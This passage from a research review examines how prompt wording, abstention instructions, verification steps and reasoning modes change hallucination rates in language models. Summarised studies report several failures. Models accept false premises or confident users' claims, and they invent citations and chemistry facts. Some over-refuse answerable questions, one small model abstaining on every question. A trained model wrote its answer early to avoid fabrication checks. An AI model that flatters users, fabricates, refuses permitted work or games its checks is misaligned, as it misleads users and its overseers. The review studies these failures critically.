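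Suppose two styles are equally reliable on average, but the hallucination rates of different wordings within each style have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If researchers test one wording of each style, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points. A gap of 10 points or more would then appear by chance about one time in six, however many questions they asked. If they average the rates over ten wordings of each style, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 5 × √(2/10), or about 2 points, and a chance gap of 10 points becomes extremely unlikely.

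Nobody knows how large this variation is for hallucination in written answers. It was around one point for accuracy in the table above, but the large changes in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's scores suggest that a short phrase can have a much bigger effect on some models. Dasu and colleagues used one template for each frame, and Naser and Sato used one prompt for each condition. Dobariya and Kumar used several phrases for most tones but reported only the average for each tone, so their results do not show whether two rude phrases had the same effect.

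## Instructions to be brief, use evidence, admit ignorance or check

Developers and users also give models direct instructions, often in the system prompt. Common ones are to be brief, rely on evidence, admit ignorance and check the answer. Some of these change the hallucination rate far more than politeness or rudeness changes accuracy, but those that prevent the most false answers also tend to reduce the number of correct ones.

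### Brevity and false premises

Brief answers may contain fewer errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* found that longer biographies and descriptions contained a larger share of false claims. However, asking for a short answer can lead to more errors when the question is based on a mistake.

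*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, asked 17 models serious questions based on satirical articles and forum jokes. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. No such plan existed, but a sample answer said Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement called "Colère".

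Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral system prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", with prompts that asked for brevity, such as "you must answer the question in a few words". When told to be brief, 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting the false story, with scores falling by up to 20%. The researchers used four wordings for each condition, so the result doesn't depend on a single phrase.

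*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that a model needs space to reject a false premise, explain the mistake and give accurate information. That may be part of the reason, but a model can reject a false premise in as few as five words, such as "There is no such plan". Three of the four brief prompts also tell the model that it "must answer", compared with one of the four neutral prompts. That command could discourage a model from challenging the question, whatever the length of its answer.

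The result is also weak evidence about ordinary factual questions. If a question had a sensible answer, the judges accepted any answer that did not repeat the joke, even if it was wrong.

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether the user's tone affects how well models reject myths, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. In some prompts the user sounded unsure ("Could it be true that…"), while in others the user sounded confident ("I firmly believe that…") or cited a clever teacher. Confidence made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting the claims, by up to 15%. Sathyanathan and colleagues similarly found that models challenged false claims less often when the user took them for granted.

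A model's sensitivity to brevity instructions seems to be separate from its sensitivity to a confident tone. Instructions to be brief significantly affected all three Claude models in the test, but a confident tone affected none of them. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the reverse pattern.

The first edition of the Phare benchmark focused on non-reasoning models. The second added reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but accepted subtle false premises as often as other models. The announcement gives no new results on instructions to be brief.

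### Having a document and being told to cite one

Requests for evidence can mean different things. "Answer from the attached report" gives the model text it can copy and a reader can check. "According to Wikipedia" gives it no new text, but may make it more likely to use wording it learned from Wikipedia. "Include citations" asks for additional content, which the model may have to make up if it has no sources.

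In *"According to…"*, Weller and colleagues (2023) tested prompts that direct models to rely on Wikipedia, such as an instruction to use only information that could be attributed to it. The answers shared more exact strings of characters with Wikipedia and were often more accurate. Prompts that discouraged the use of Wikipedia reduced this overlap. But overlap doesn't prove accuracy, since a model can join two phrases from Wikipedia into a false sentence.

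Models asked for citations can still give incorrect ones. *HalluHard* (2026) told every model to include citations in its text and counted the incorrect references in conversations about research questions. The totals ranged from 152 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning to 433 for DeepSeek-Reasoner. These are counts, not rates, so a model that cited more papers had more chances to be wrong. Every model received the instruction, so the test cannot show whether it increased or reduced other errors. It does show that a citation does not guarantee that the model consulted a source.

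Even when given a real document, a model can go beyond the text or answer a question the text does not cover. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a system prompt that told models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Of the 50 questions, 10 came with enough information to answer. The other 40 had missing, irrelevant or contradictory information, or came with a demand for a confident answer that the evidence couldn't support.

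The instruction reduced the hallucination rate from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each refused one of the ten questions they could have answered. With so few questions, the true rate of these unnecessary refusals could be much higher or lower.

Hintsanen counted any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained. Without the instruction, 10 of GPT-4o mini's 19 hallucinations were answers to questions whose two sources contradicted each other. Such an answer can mislead by hiding the disagreement, but it may still be faithful to one source.

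A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one from the model's memory. The models had a hallucination rate of 100% without the instruction, and the two GPT-4o models had a rate of 0% with it. A reply also had to begin with the word "abstain" to count as an abstention, and a model without the instruction has no reason to use that word. The test measures whether models follow an instruction and gives almost no information about how often they state falsehoods.

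### Permission to say "I don't know"

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off more clearly because all its questions had known answers. It compared several prompts on PopQA, a test with many obscure facts. The plain prompt was only "Answer the following question." Another added, "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'"

A longer prompt listed +1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", though no one actually awarded the points. It also asked the model to state its confidence. A system prompt listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

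The table shows the results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| | "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| | Points and principles | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| | "I don't know" | 48 | 23 | 30 |
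| | Points and principles | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| | "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| | Points and principles | 22 | 23 | 55 |

The simple permission removed 45 of GPT-5 mini's 52 wrong answers, but also half of its right ones. The longer prompt removed 32 wrong answers and only 9 right ones. On Artificial Analysis's net score, right answers minus wrong ones, GPT-5 mini scores about 16 with either of these prompts and −6 with the plain prompt. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone checking a drug dose might prefer the simple permission because it leaves fewer wrong answers, but someone doing a quiz would not.

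When given simple permission to abstain, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, did so on almost every question, which stopped it from hallucinating but also made it useless.

The prompt's effect on the hallucination rate is even larger if the denominator is the questions not answered correctly, as in AA-Omniscience. For GPT-5 mini, the rate falls from 95% with the plain prompt to 8% with the simple permission. That is a drop of 87 points from a change of prompt alone. (The appendix lists the model's technical name as gpt-5.5, so it may not have been GPT-5 mini.)

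Both of these prompts also asked for a best guess after any "I don't know". GPT-5 mini's guesses in these cases were right about 36% of the time with the simple permission, compared with 20% with the longer prompt. The longer prompt was therefore better at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. But the model might have abstained less often if the prompts hadn't allowed a guess.

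The models did not decide when to answer by calculating their expected score. With the announced values, answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 70%. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 1 point to 100, that threshold rises to more than 99%, and a model that maximized its expected score would answer almost nothing. When this change was tested, apparently without the five principles, GPT-5 mini still answered 69% of the questions. About 42% of its answers were wrong with either penalty. Raising the reward for "I don't know" had a much stronger effect.

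Removing other parts of the prompt also changed the results. Without the principles, GPT-5 mini answered 68% of the questions instead of 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 42%. Without the request for a confidence score, the model answered only 25% of the questions.

On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of questions, the longer prompt was much less effective. GPT-5 mini gave 87 wrong answers per 100 questions with the plain prompt and 64 with the longer one. The simple permission cut wrong answers to 13, but it also cut right answers from 13 to 3.

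Models also differ in how readily they abstain when given the same prompt. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated in 30% of its responses, compared with 59% for Gemma. An instruction that makes one model suitably careful could therefore make another refuse far too often.

### Invented details in patient cases

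Permission to admit ignorance is harder to act on when the user has supplied the false information. Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, a physical sign or a disease. They gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

A cautionary prompt told six models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. It reduced their average hallucination rate from 66% to 44% of responses. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which largely removes the randomness from the choice of tokens, made no significant difference.

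These are large improvements, but the models still accepted the invented detail in more than two fifths of the responses. Every case contained an invention, so the experiment also could not measure how often the warning would make a model treat a real but rare disease as invented. Doctors would need to know that before using such a prompt, because a missed diagnosis can do as much harm as an invented one.

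### Drafting, questioning and revising

Instead of asking a model to be careful, a developer can make it check its answer in stages. Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced one such method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). One of their examples asks for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts an answer, which includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
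3. It answers each question separately, ideally without seeing the draft. The answer to this one is Chicago.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected list without Clinton.

The separation in step 3 matters because a model that still has the draft in its context is more likely to repeat the mistake. The method also relies on the model being more accurate on separate questions than in its first answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that about 17% of the names in a model's lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. Bhagat and colleagues found something similar when they turned errors in stories into direct questions.

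For Llama 65B, an early Meta model, the method reduced the number of wrong names per list by 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of right names by 36%, from 0.59 to 0.38. The model also had to generate much more text. The method cannot help when the model repeats a wrong answer from the draft when answering the test question.

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, December 2025) found that chain-of-verification increased divergent creativity, the variety or novelty of what a model produces, on programming problems and story writing. Banerjee and colleagues had expected it to fall, and Sui and colleagues had similarly worried that removing hallucination might damage other abilities.

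In programming, the measure was the share of techniques in a solution that did not appear in any of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. It rose by up to 12.5% for Llama 1B and by 2% to 4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, relative to their normal scores. Mistral 7B's results ranged from a 3% fall to a 2% rise. In stories, the measure was the variety of word sequences, which rose by roughly 5% to 8% for the two Llama models and about 2% for Mistral.

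Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft stops a model from settling on its first idea. They didn't compare this with a simple request to revise, which might have produced the same gain. Their measures of creativity are also narrow. An unusual programming technique counts as novel even if the program fails, and varied wording can make a dull story score well. They didn't measure hallucination either, so the study doesn't show that the models became both more truthful and more creative. The results still count against the idea that checking must make models less inventive. Another method they tried, which changes how the model calculates token probabilities, did slightly reduce divergent creativity.

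A separate program can also check the model's answers. Hintsanen's version asked the model the same question three times, then asked it again in different words, and measured how well the answers agreed and how many of their words appeared in the supplied text. It blocked answers with a low combined score. This reduced GPT-4o mini's hallucination rate from 38% to 20% without blocking answers to any of the ten answerable questions. But it let through seven of the ten answers based on contradictory sources, because the model kept choosing the same side. Agreement between answers shows that a model is consistent, so it can't reveal the stable errors that Ganesh and colleagues described.

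### Dividing hallucination between prompt and model

If instructions can remove so many false answers, it is tempting to ask how much hallucination is the prompt's fault and how much is the model's. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, a paper in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to answer this with two scores:

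prompt sensitivity = average of |rate with each prompt − mean rate across prompts|, for one model

model variability = average of |rate of each model − mean rate across models|, for one prompt

They tested five open models with five types of prompt. A model with high sensitivity and low variability has mostly "prompt-dominant" hallucinations, and one with low sensitivity and high variability has mostly "model-dominant" ones. Hallucinations are "mixed-origin" if both scores are high and "unclassified" if both are low. The cutoffs between high and low are the medians, 0.079 for sensitivity and 0.057 for variability.

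| Model | Share of answers with errors | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed-origin |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed-origin |
| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed-origin |

The scores do not support these labels. Mistral is below both cutoffs, so by the paper's rule its hallucinations should be unclassified. Gwen is exactly at both cutoffs. The cutoffs also depend on which five models were tested, so adding a sixth could change a model's label even if its behaviour stayed the same.

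Model variability has a more basic problem. The formula compares several models on one prompt, so it should give one score per prompt, but the paper reports one score per model. Perhaps each score shows how far that model's rate was from the others' average. If so, a model would score high for hallucinating either unusually rarely or unusually often. DeepSeek has the highest variability and the lowest error rate of the five models, yet the paper treats its high variability as a sign of flaws inside the model.

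Even with better scores, dividing responsibility for hallucinations between the prompt and the model would be doubtful, because the probability of any answer depends on both together. A false premise in a prompt may cause an error in one model but not in another, so neither the prompt nor the model has a fixed share of that error. Researchers can measure how much the hallucination rate changes when they vary one and hold the other constant, but the result applies only to the prompts and models they chose.

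The reported rates are also inconsistent. LLaMA 2's rate on TruthfulQA is 27.8% in one table and 31.2% in another. The paper gives rates for GPT-4 but lists the lack of any GPT-4 test as a limitation.

Anh-Hoang and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 38.3% for vague prompts and 18.1% for chain-of-thought prompts, although they write elsewhere that changing the type of prompt makes only small differences. The gap may arise partly because the prompts themselves contain different answers. In their examples, the vague prompt asks about the Swiss capital, "which I think is Geneva", while the chain-of-thought prompt works through the question and ends with the correct answer, Bern.

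## Step-by-step reasoning in prompts and in reasoning models

Some tests of step-by-step reasoning are fairer than Anh-Hoang and colleagues' comparison of prompts, but they cover two different things, chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, for instance with the phrase "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model has been trained further to produce a long reasoning trace before its answer without being asked, and often has a setting that turns the trace on or off.

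Results for step-by-step prompts are weak evidence about reasoning models, and vice versa. Training changes the model itself, so comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one also picks up differences in training data and methods. Turning thinking on and off in a single model is a better test of the effect of reasoning. In Qwen3, a family of open models, the switch is itself a small change to the prompt. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software turns thinking off by placing an empty reasoning block after the question, and the model then goes straight to its answer.

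*Thinking Inertia* (2026), which tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash among others, reports that models can keep writing out their reasoning before the answer even with thinking turned off. Comparisons of models with thinking on and off may therefore understate the difference that reasoning makes.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

The early evidence for chain-of-thought prompting comes from models that answered before reasoning. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 answered correctly that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

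One set of 500 questions asked whether a number was prime, a second set of 500 asked whether a US senator from a certain state had attended a certain college, and a third set of 500 asked whether a list of twelve flights connected two cities. Accuracy was below 50% in almost every case. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time and GPT-3.5 98% of the time, so both models usually gave an answer before working through the problem.

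Once a model has written "No", every later token depends on it, and the natural way to continue is with a reason. If the number in question is prime, that reason has to be a false factor. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. When asked about such false claims separately, GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In a version of the paper published in 2024, LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, rejected 94%.

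These percentages may overstate the models' knowledge. All the claims in the check were false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well without any knowledge. In the main questions, the correct answer was always "yes" for the primes and "no" for the senators and flights, so a bias towards one word could also have caused some of the errors.

Adding "Let's think step by step" sharply reduced both GPT models' error rates, to zero on the senators, about 10% on the primes and about 30% on the flights. The phrase gets the model to work through the problem before answering, so it doesn't commit to an answer early. It also gives the model more computation, because the model runs once for each token it writes. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that a model of this type cannot solve large prime or flight problems in a single run, however much it has learned.

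Errors could still snowball within the reasoning. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 listed three flights from a city that had only two, then used the invented one in its route. When three questions were combined into one, such as whether any of three numbers was not prime, both models were wrong more than half the time even with the phrase. On the original questions, the phrase had mixed effects on LLaMA-2.

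The snowballing experiments show that the order of answer and explanation can matter, and that a model may reject a claim it has just made up. Chain-of-verification uses the second finding by asking the model about each claim separately. But current reasoning models already work through a problem before answering, and the experiments do not show whether telling them to think step by step helps further.

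### How reasoning helps a model remember

Reasoning helps models answer even questions that only require recalling a fact, such as the date an engineer joined a hall of fame. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found this in *Thinking to Recall* by switching reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Without documents or a search tool, the models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates to ask about people, places and other things.

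To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to match the length of the original trace. The table shows how often a single answer was right.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
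| Only traces whose recalled facts were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The meaningless text produced about three quarters as much gain as normal reasoning on the first set and almost nine tenths as much on the second. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the text mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of meaningless text and then declined.

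The content of the reasoning also helped. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that contained the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. The model again named Birendra, but it named a different king when they gave it filler text of the same length instead.

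Gekhman and colleagues conclude that recalled facts account for most of the benefit. Their main measure, like *StoryCoder*'s, requires only one right answer among several attempts, and they allow up to 100. Recalled facts seem to matter more on that measure than for a single answer, which is what a user normally gets. Neither measure distinguishes a wrong answer from "I don't know", so the experiment shows that reasoning produced more right answers, but not whether it changed the hallucination rate.

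### False facts in the reasoning

A model that recalls facts to reach an answer can also recall false ones. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash web search and had it check the facts in 100 of its own reasoning traces for each question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

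Hard questions could explain these gaps, since a model that knows little about a subject will probably get both the background and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces with and without a false fact for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted each question's share of right answers in traces with a false fact against its share in clean traces and fitted a line. A slope of 1 through the origin would mean that false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the fitted lines pass close to the origin, a model that answered a question correctly in 50% of clean traces would do so in about 42% or 43% of traces with a false fact.

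This gap is much smaller than the 39-point gap in the overall EntityQuestions figures, so question difficulty probably explains most of those 39 points. Even the smaller gap may be partly a statistical effect, because some of the clean-trace shares come from only ten or so traces, and random error in the values on the horizontal axis makes a fitted line flatter. The researchers also did not insert false facts into traces to test their effect. Something else may have started a trace in the wrong direction and led to both the false fact and the wrong answer.

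Keeping only traces whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy by about three points on each set (last row of the table), but someone would have to check the facts first.

### Right answers that thinking overturned

An average gain can hide losses on individual questions. Wang and colleagues compared five Qwen3 models' answers to the same TriviaQA questions with thinking off and on. They use the term "thinking-induced hallucination" for cases where a model answers correctly with thinking off but incorrectly with it on.

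| Model size (parameters) | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| 4 billion | 39.8% | 46.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 56.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 62.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

The figures above are shares of the whole test. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the overturned answers were 7.5% of all questions but 14% of those it had answered correctly without thinking. With thinking, the largest model lost 10% of its correct answers and the smallest lost 22%.

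When asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that traces like this often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". They suggest that when a model is unsure of a fact, a longer trace adds no evidence and gives it more chances to follow a false association.

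Thinking probably did not cause all of these reversals. The models chose their tokens partly at random in both settings, so a second run without thinking would also have turned some right answers into wrong ones. The 7.5% includes this variation, which may be large, judging by Ganesh and colleagues' work on trivial prompt changes. The two settings also used slightly different amounts of randomness. The net gains with thinking, about 4 to 7 points, are more reliable evidence.

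The researchers also tried to reduce the losses through training. Their method has a model answer each question several times, mostly with thinking but sometimes without, and rewards each answer by comparing it with the group's average. A wrong answer reached by thinking therefore earns less than a correct answer given directly. The 4-billion model's average accuracy on six factual tests rose from 22.8% to 25.5%, and the 8-billion model's from 27.6% to 29.6%. On the three tests where the researchers checked the smaller model for overturned answers, it had fewer after training.

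### Questions about things that do not exist

When a question has no answer, recalling more facts cannot help, and the model has to recognise that it should abstain. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", from parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text, then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place.

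Any reply that did not abstain counted as a hallucination. These are the rates for invented terms, as a share of all replies that reached a final answer:

| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
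| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

The first three rows show reasoning models, which usually identified a term as nonexistent when asked whether it existed, but often invented a meaning, date or place when the question assumed it did. This fits the earlier evidence that models tend to accept a request's assumptions. Asking first whether something is real seems a sensible precaution for a user who is unsure.

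Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than others on the last three kinds of question. Most of the non-reasoning models they tested had much lower rates, but Gemma 3 12B's were higher than either reasoning model's. Because the test included only two reasoning models, and the models also differ in size, developer and training data, it is hard to tell whether reasoning is responsible.

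The two settings of GPT-OSS-20B are easier to compare. The medium setting had lower rates of invention than the low one for all four kinds of question, so more reasoning did not steadily increase invention. However, the medium setting often reached the token limit before giving an answer, and the rates exclude those cases. If the model was especially likely to run out of space on questions it would have answered wrongly, excluding them accounts for part of the improvement.

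Abstaining did not prevent all false statements either. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model abstained, and 11 contained false information about related things.

A better-matched test was less favourable to reasoning. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models on the same unanswerable questions with thinking off and on. Without search results, turning thinking on reduced the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points. With search results, it raised the rate by an average of 11.6 points for six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average for the other seven models.

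Together with the recall experiments, this suggests that thinking makes models more likely to attempt an answer, as well as better at finding the right one. Both changes can look like progress on a test where every question has an answer, but the greater tendency to answer leads to errors on unanswerable questions.

### Describing a scene and predicting what happens next

When all the information is in the prompt, the effect of thinking can also depend on the kind of question. Liu, Gangal and colleagues' *HalluWorld* (2026) gave models descriptions of small grid-based worlds, with features such as locked doors, fire and rising water, and tested them with two kinds of questions. Perceptual questions were about the current description, such as whether it included a certain object. Causal questions required a prediction, such as which squares would still be passable after more flooding. A program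 tracked the true state of each world, so no model judge was needed to grade the answers.

Liu and colleagues tested two Anthropic models with and without thinking, and made the same comparison on questions about chess positions. The table gives the share of questions answered wrongly, which they call the hallucination rate.

| Questions | Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | Claude Opus 4.6, thinking on | Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on |
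|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, perceptual | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Grid, causal | 20.1% | 25.2% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Grid, all | 5.9% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Chess, causal | 50.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Chess, all | 33.3% | 24.7% | 39.7% | 19.8% |

In the grid worlds, thinking roughly halved the perceptual errors but increased the causal ones by 4 to 5 points. The researchers suggest that the model can find a perceptual answer by reading the text carefully, but has to imagine a series of intermediate states to make a prediction, and a longer trace leaves more room to invent them. The increase in causal errors is surprising because the thinking trace could use up to 16,000 tokens, compared with 256 for a direct answer.

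The chess results are evidence against a general rule that thinking harms causal answers. Causal chess questions also require a model to imagine future positions, yet thinking slightly reduced errors on them and greatly reduced errors overall. A third set of tests used records of software work in a Linux terminal. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on these rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% with the most thinking, and every type of question improved. The harm to causal answers may be specific to the grid worlds or to these two models.

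In the terminal tests, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy from 86.4% to about 95%. But on questions where the right answer was "cannot determine", it did worse at three of the four reasoning levels than with no reasoning. This resembles the fall in abstention in *DeclineCraft*.

A wrong prediction about floodwater counts as hallucination, but it is closer to a miscalculation than to a fabrication such as an invented reference.

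### Invented chemistry beside correct answers

Reasoning can contain fabrication even when the answer is right. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason about molecules. The models' reasoning traces often mention functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms such as a carboxylic acid, and a program can check whether a molecule contains one. The researchers counted a claim as fabricated only if the group was missing from the question, the model's answer and any reference answer.

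One of the models, Chem-R, had to identify molecules from written descriptions. It got 41% of them exactly right, but nearly a third of those right answers came with at least one fabricated claim. In one case, the reasoning trace mentioned nitrogen atoms, but the model correctly answered with a molecule that has none. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average fabrication score was almost the same for right answers (6.4) and wrong answers (6.8).

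This differs from the trivia experiments, in which false facts tended to accompany wrong answers. The difference is probably because the chemistry questions supplied much of the necessary information. When the researchers replaced a functional group in the trace with a wrong one, 5.1% of previously right answers became wrong, compared with 41.3% when they made the same change to the question. A model answering from memory can't get the facts from the question, so a false fact in its reasoning may be more likely to make its answer wrong.

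The trace still affected the answers, since replacing it with the trace from another molecule made about 30% of the correct ones wrong. Chem-R also drafts parts of the molecule in a standard chemical notation as it reasons, and changing those drafts hurt its answers more than changing the names of functional groups.

Li and colleagues also measured how training affected fabrication. In the general model that Chem-R was trained from, 34.7% of claims about functional groups were fabricated. Training on worked chemistry examples reduced this to 22.1%. Further training that rewarded only correct answers left it at 22.6%, as one might expect, since a correct answer earned the same reward whatever the trace contained. When the researchers continued training but rewarded a correct answer only if its trace had no fabricated claims, the rate fell to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

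The researchers note that some of that improvement may come from a shortcut. After the final stage, the model wrote its complete answer inside the trace in 22% of cases, up from 14%. A claim counts as supported if the model's own answer contains the group, so settling on an answer early makes it easy to avoid fabricated claims. The program also recognises only certain phrases about structure, so the 4.3% does not cover everything that could be false in a chemical explanation.

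### Whether better reasoning makes models less truthful

Many of the warnings about reasoning models come from comparisons of differently trained systems. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reasoning models trained only on worked examples, or only with rewards for correct answers, could make more factual errors than their ordinary counterparts, while those trained in both ways did better. But Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describe the question as unsettled, because other research found more hallucination after reward-based training even when worked examples came first. They also cite evidence that reward-based training makes models less likely to abstain from answering.

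Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, set out what it would take to settle the matter. Their survey covers 312 papers and company reports. For each comparison, they define ΔR as the change in reasoning ability and ΔF as the change in factual reliability, with higher values better for both. A trade-off exists if

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that matter, chosen before the test. The comparison must also change only one thing, use the same questions and the same grading, and rule out chance. For a thinking switch, that means using the same model with the same settings. For a training method, it means starting from the same model and keeping the rest of the training equal.

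Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources against this standard, 34 from their main collection and 24 others, and none met it. Relaxing the requirements on thresholds and statistical uncertainty did not change that. They stress that the result leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning is harmless.

Their objections apply to much of the evidence above. They note that Gekhman and colleagues observed false facts in traces but did not insert any themselves. They also object that a comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off used different prompts and sampling settings, and that thinking corrected some answers as well as overturning others. Both objections also apply to Wang and colleagues' results. *HalluWorld*'s grid worlds do not show a trade-off in this sense either, because thinking made the models worse at predicting floods, which is itself a reasoning task.

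The standard is deliberately narrow. A study that found more false answers with thinking on would not meet it unless the study also showed that reasoning had improved, although users would care about the false answers either way. *DeclineCraft*, which appeared after the survey's source cutoff of 30 August 2026, reported a 14-point fall in correct abstention, which could meet the second half of the test. To meet the first half, the same 13 models, with the same switch and settings, would have to do better on problems that need reasoning.

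## What happens inside models during role-play and stories

Bhagat and colleagues found that models often got a fact wrong in a story but right when asked about it directly. A model that puts a statue in the wrong place in a story, for example, may have had the right location available as it wrote, or it may have retrieved the location only when a question pointed to it. Researchers can't tell which from the story alone, so they examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

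If the activations separate a true claim from a false one while the text asserts the false one, the model has information it isn't using, and a different prompt might get the model to use it. If the activations don't separate the two claims, the model may lack the fact, in which case rewording the request will at best make it abstain. None of this research measures how often stories or role-play lead to fabrication. In most of the experiments, the researchers supplied the false statements and looked at how the model represented them.

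### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of thousands of numbers for every token. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether a statement is true. Building one takes four steps:

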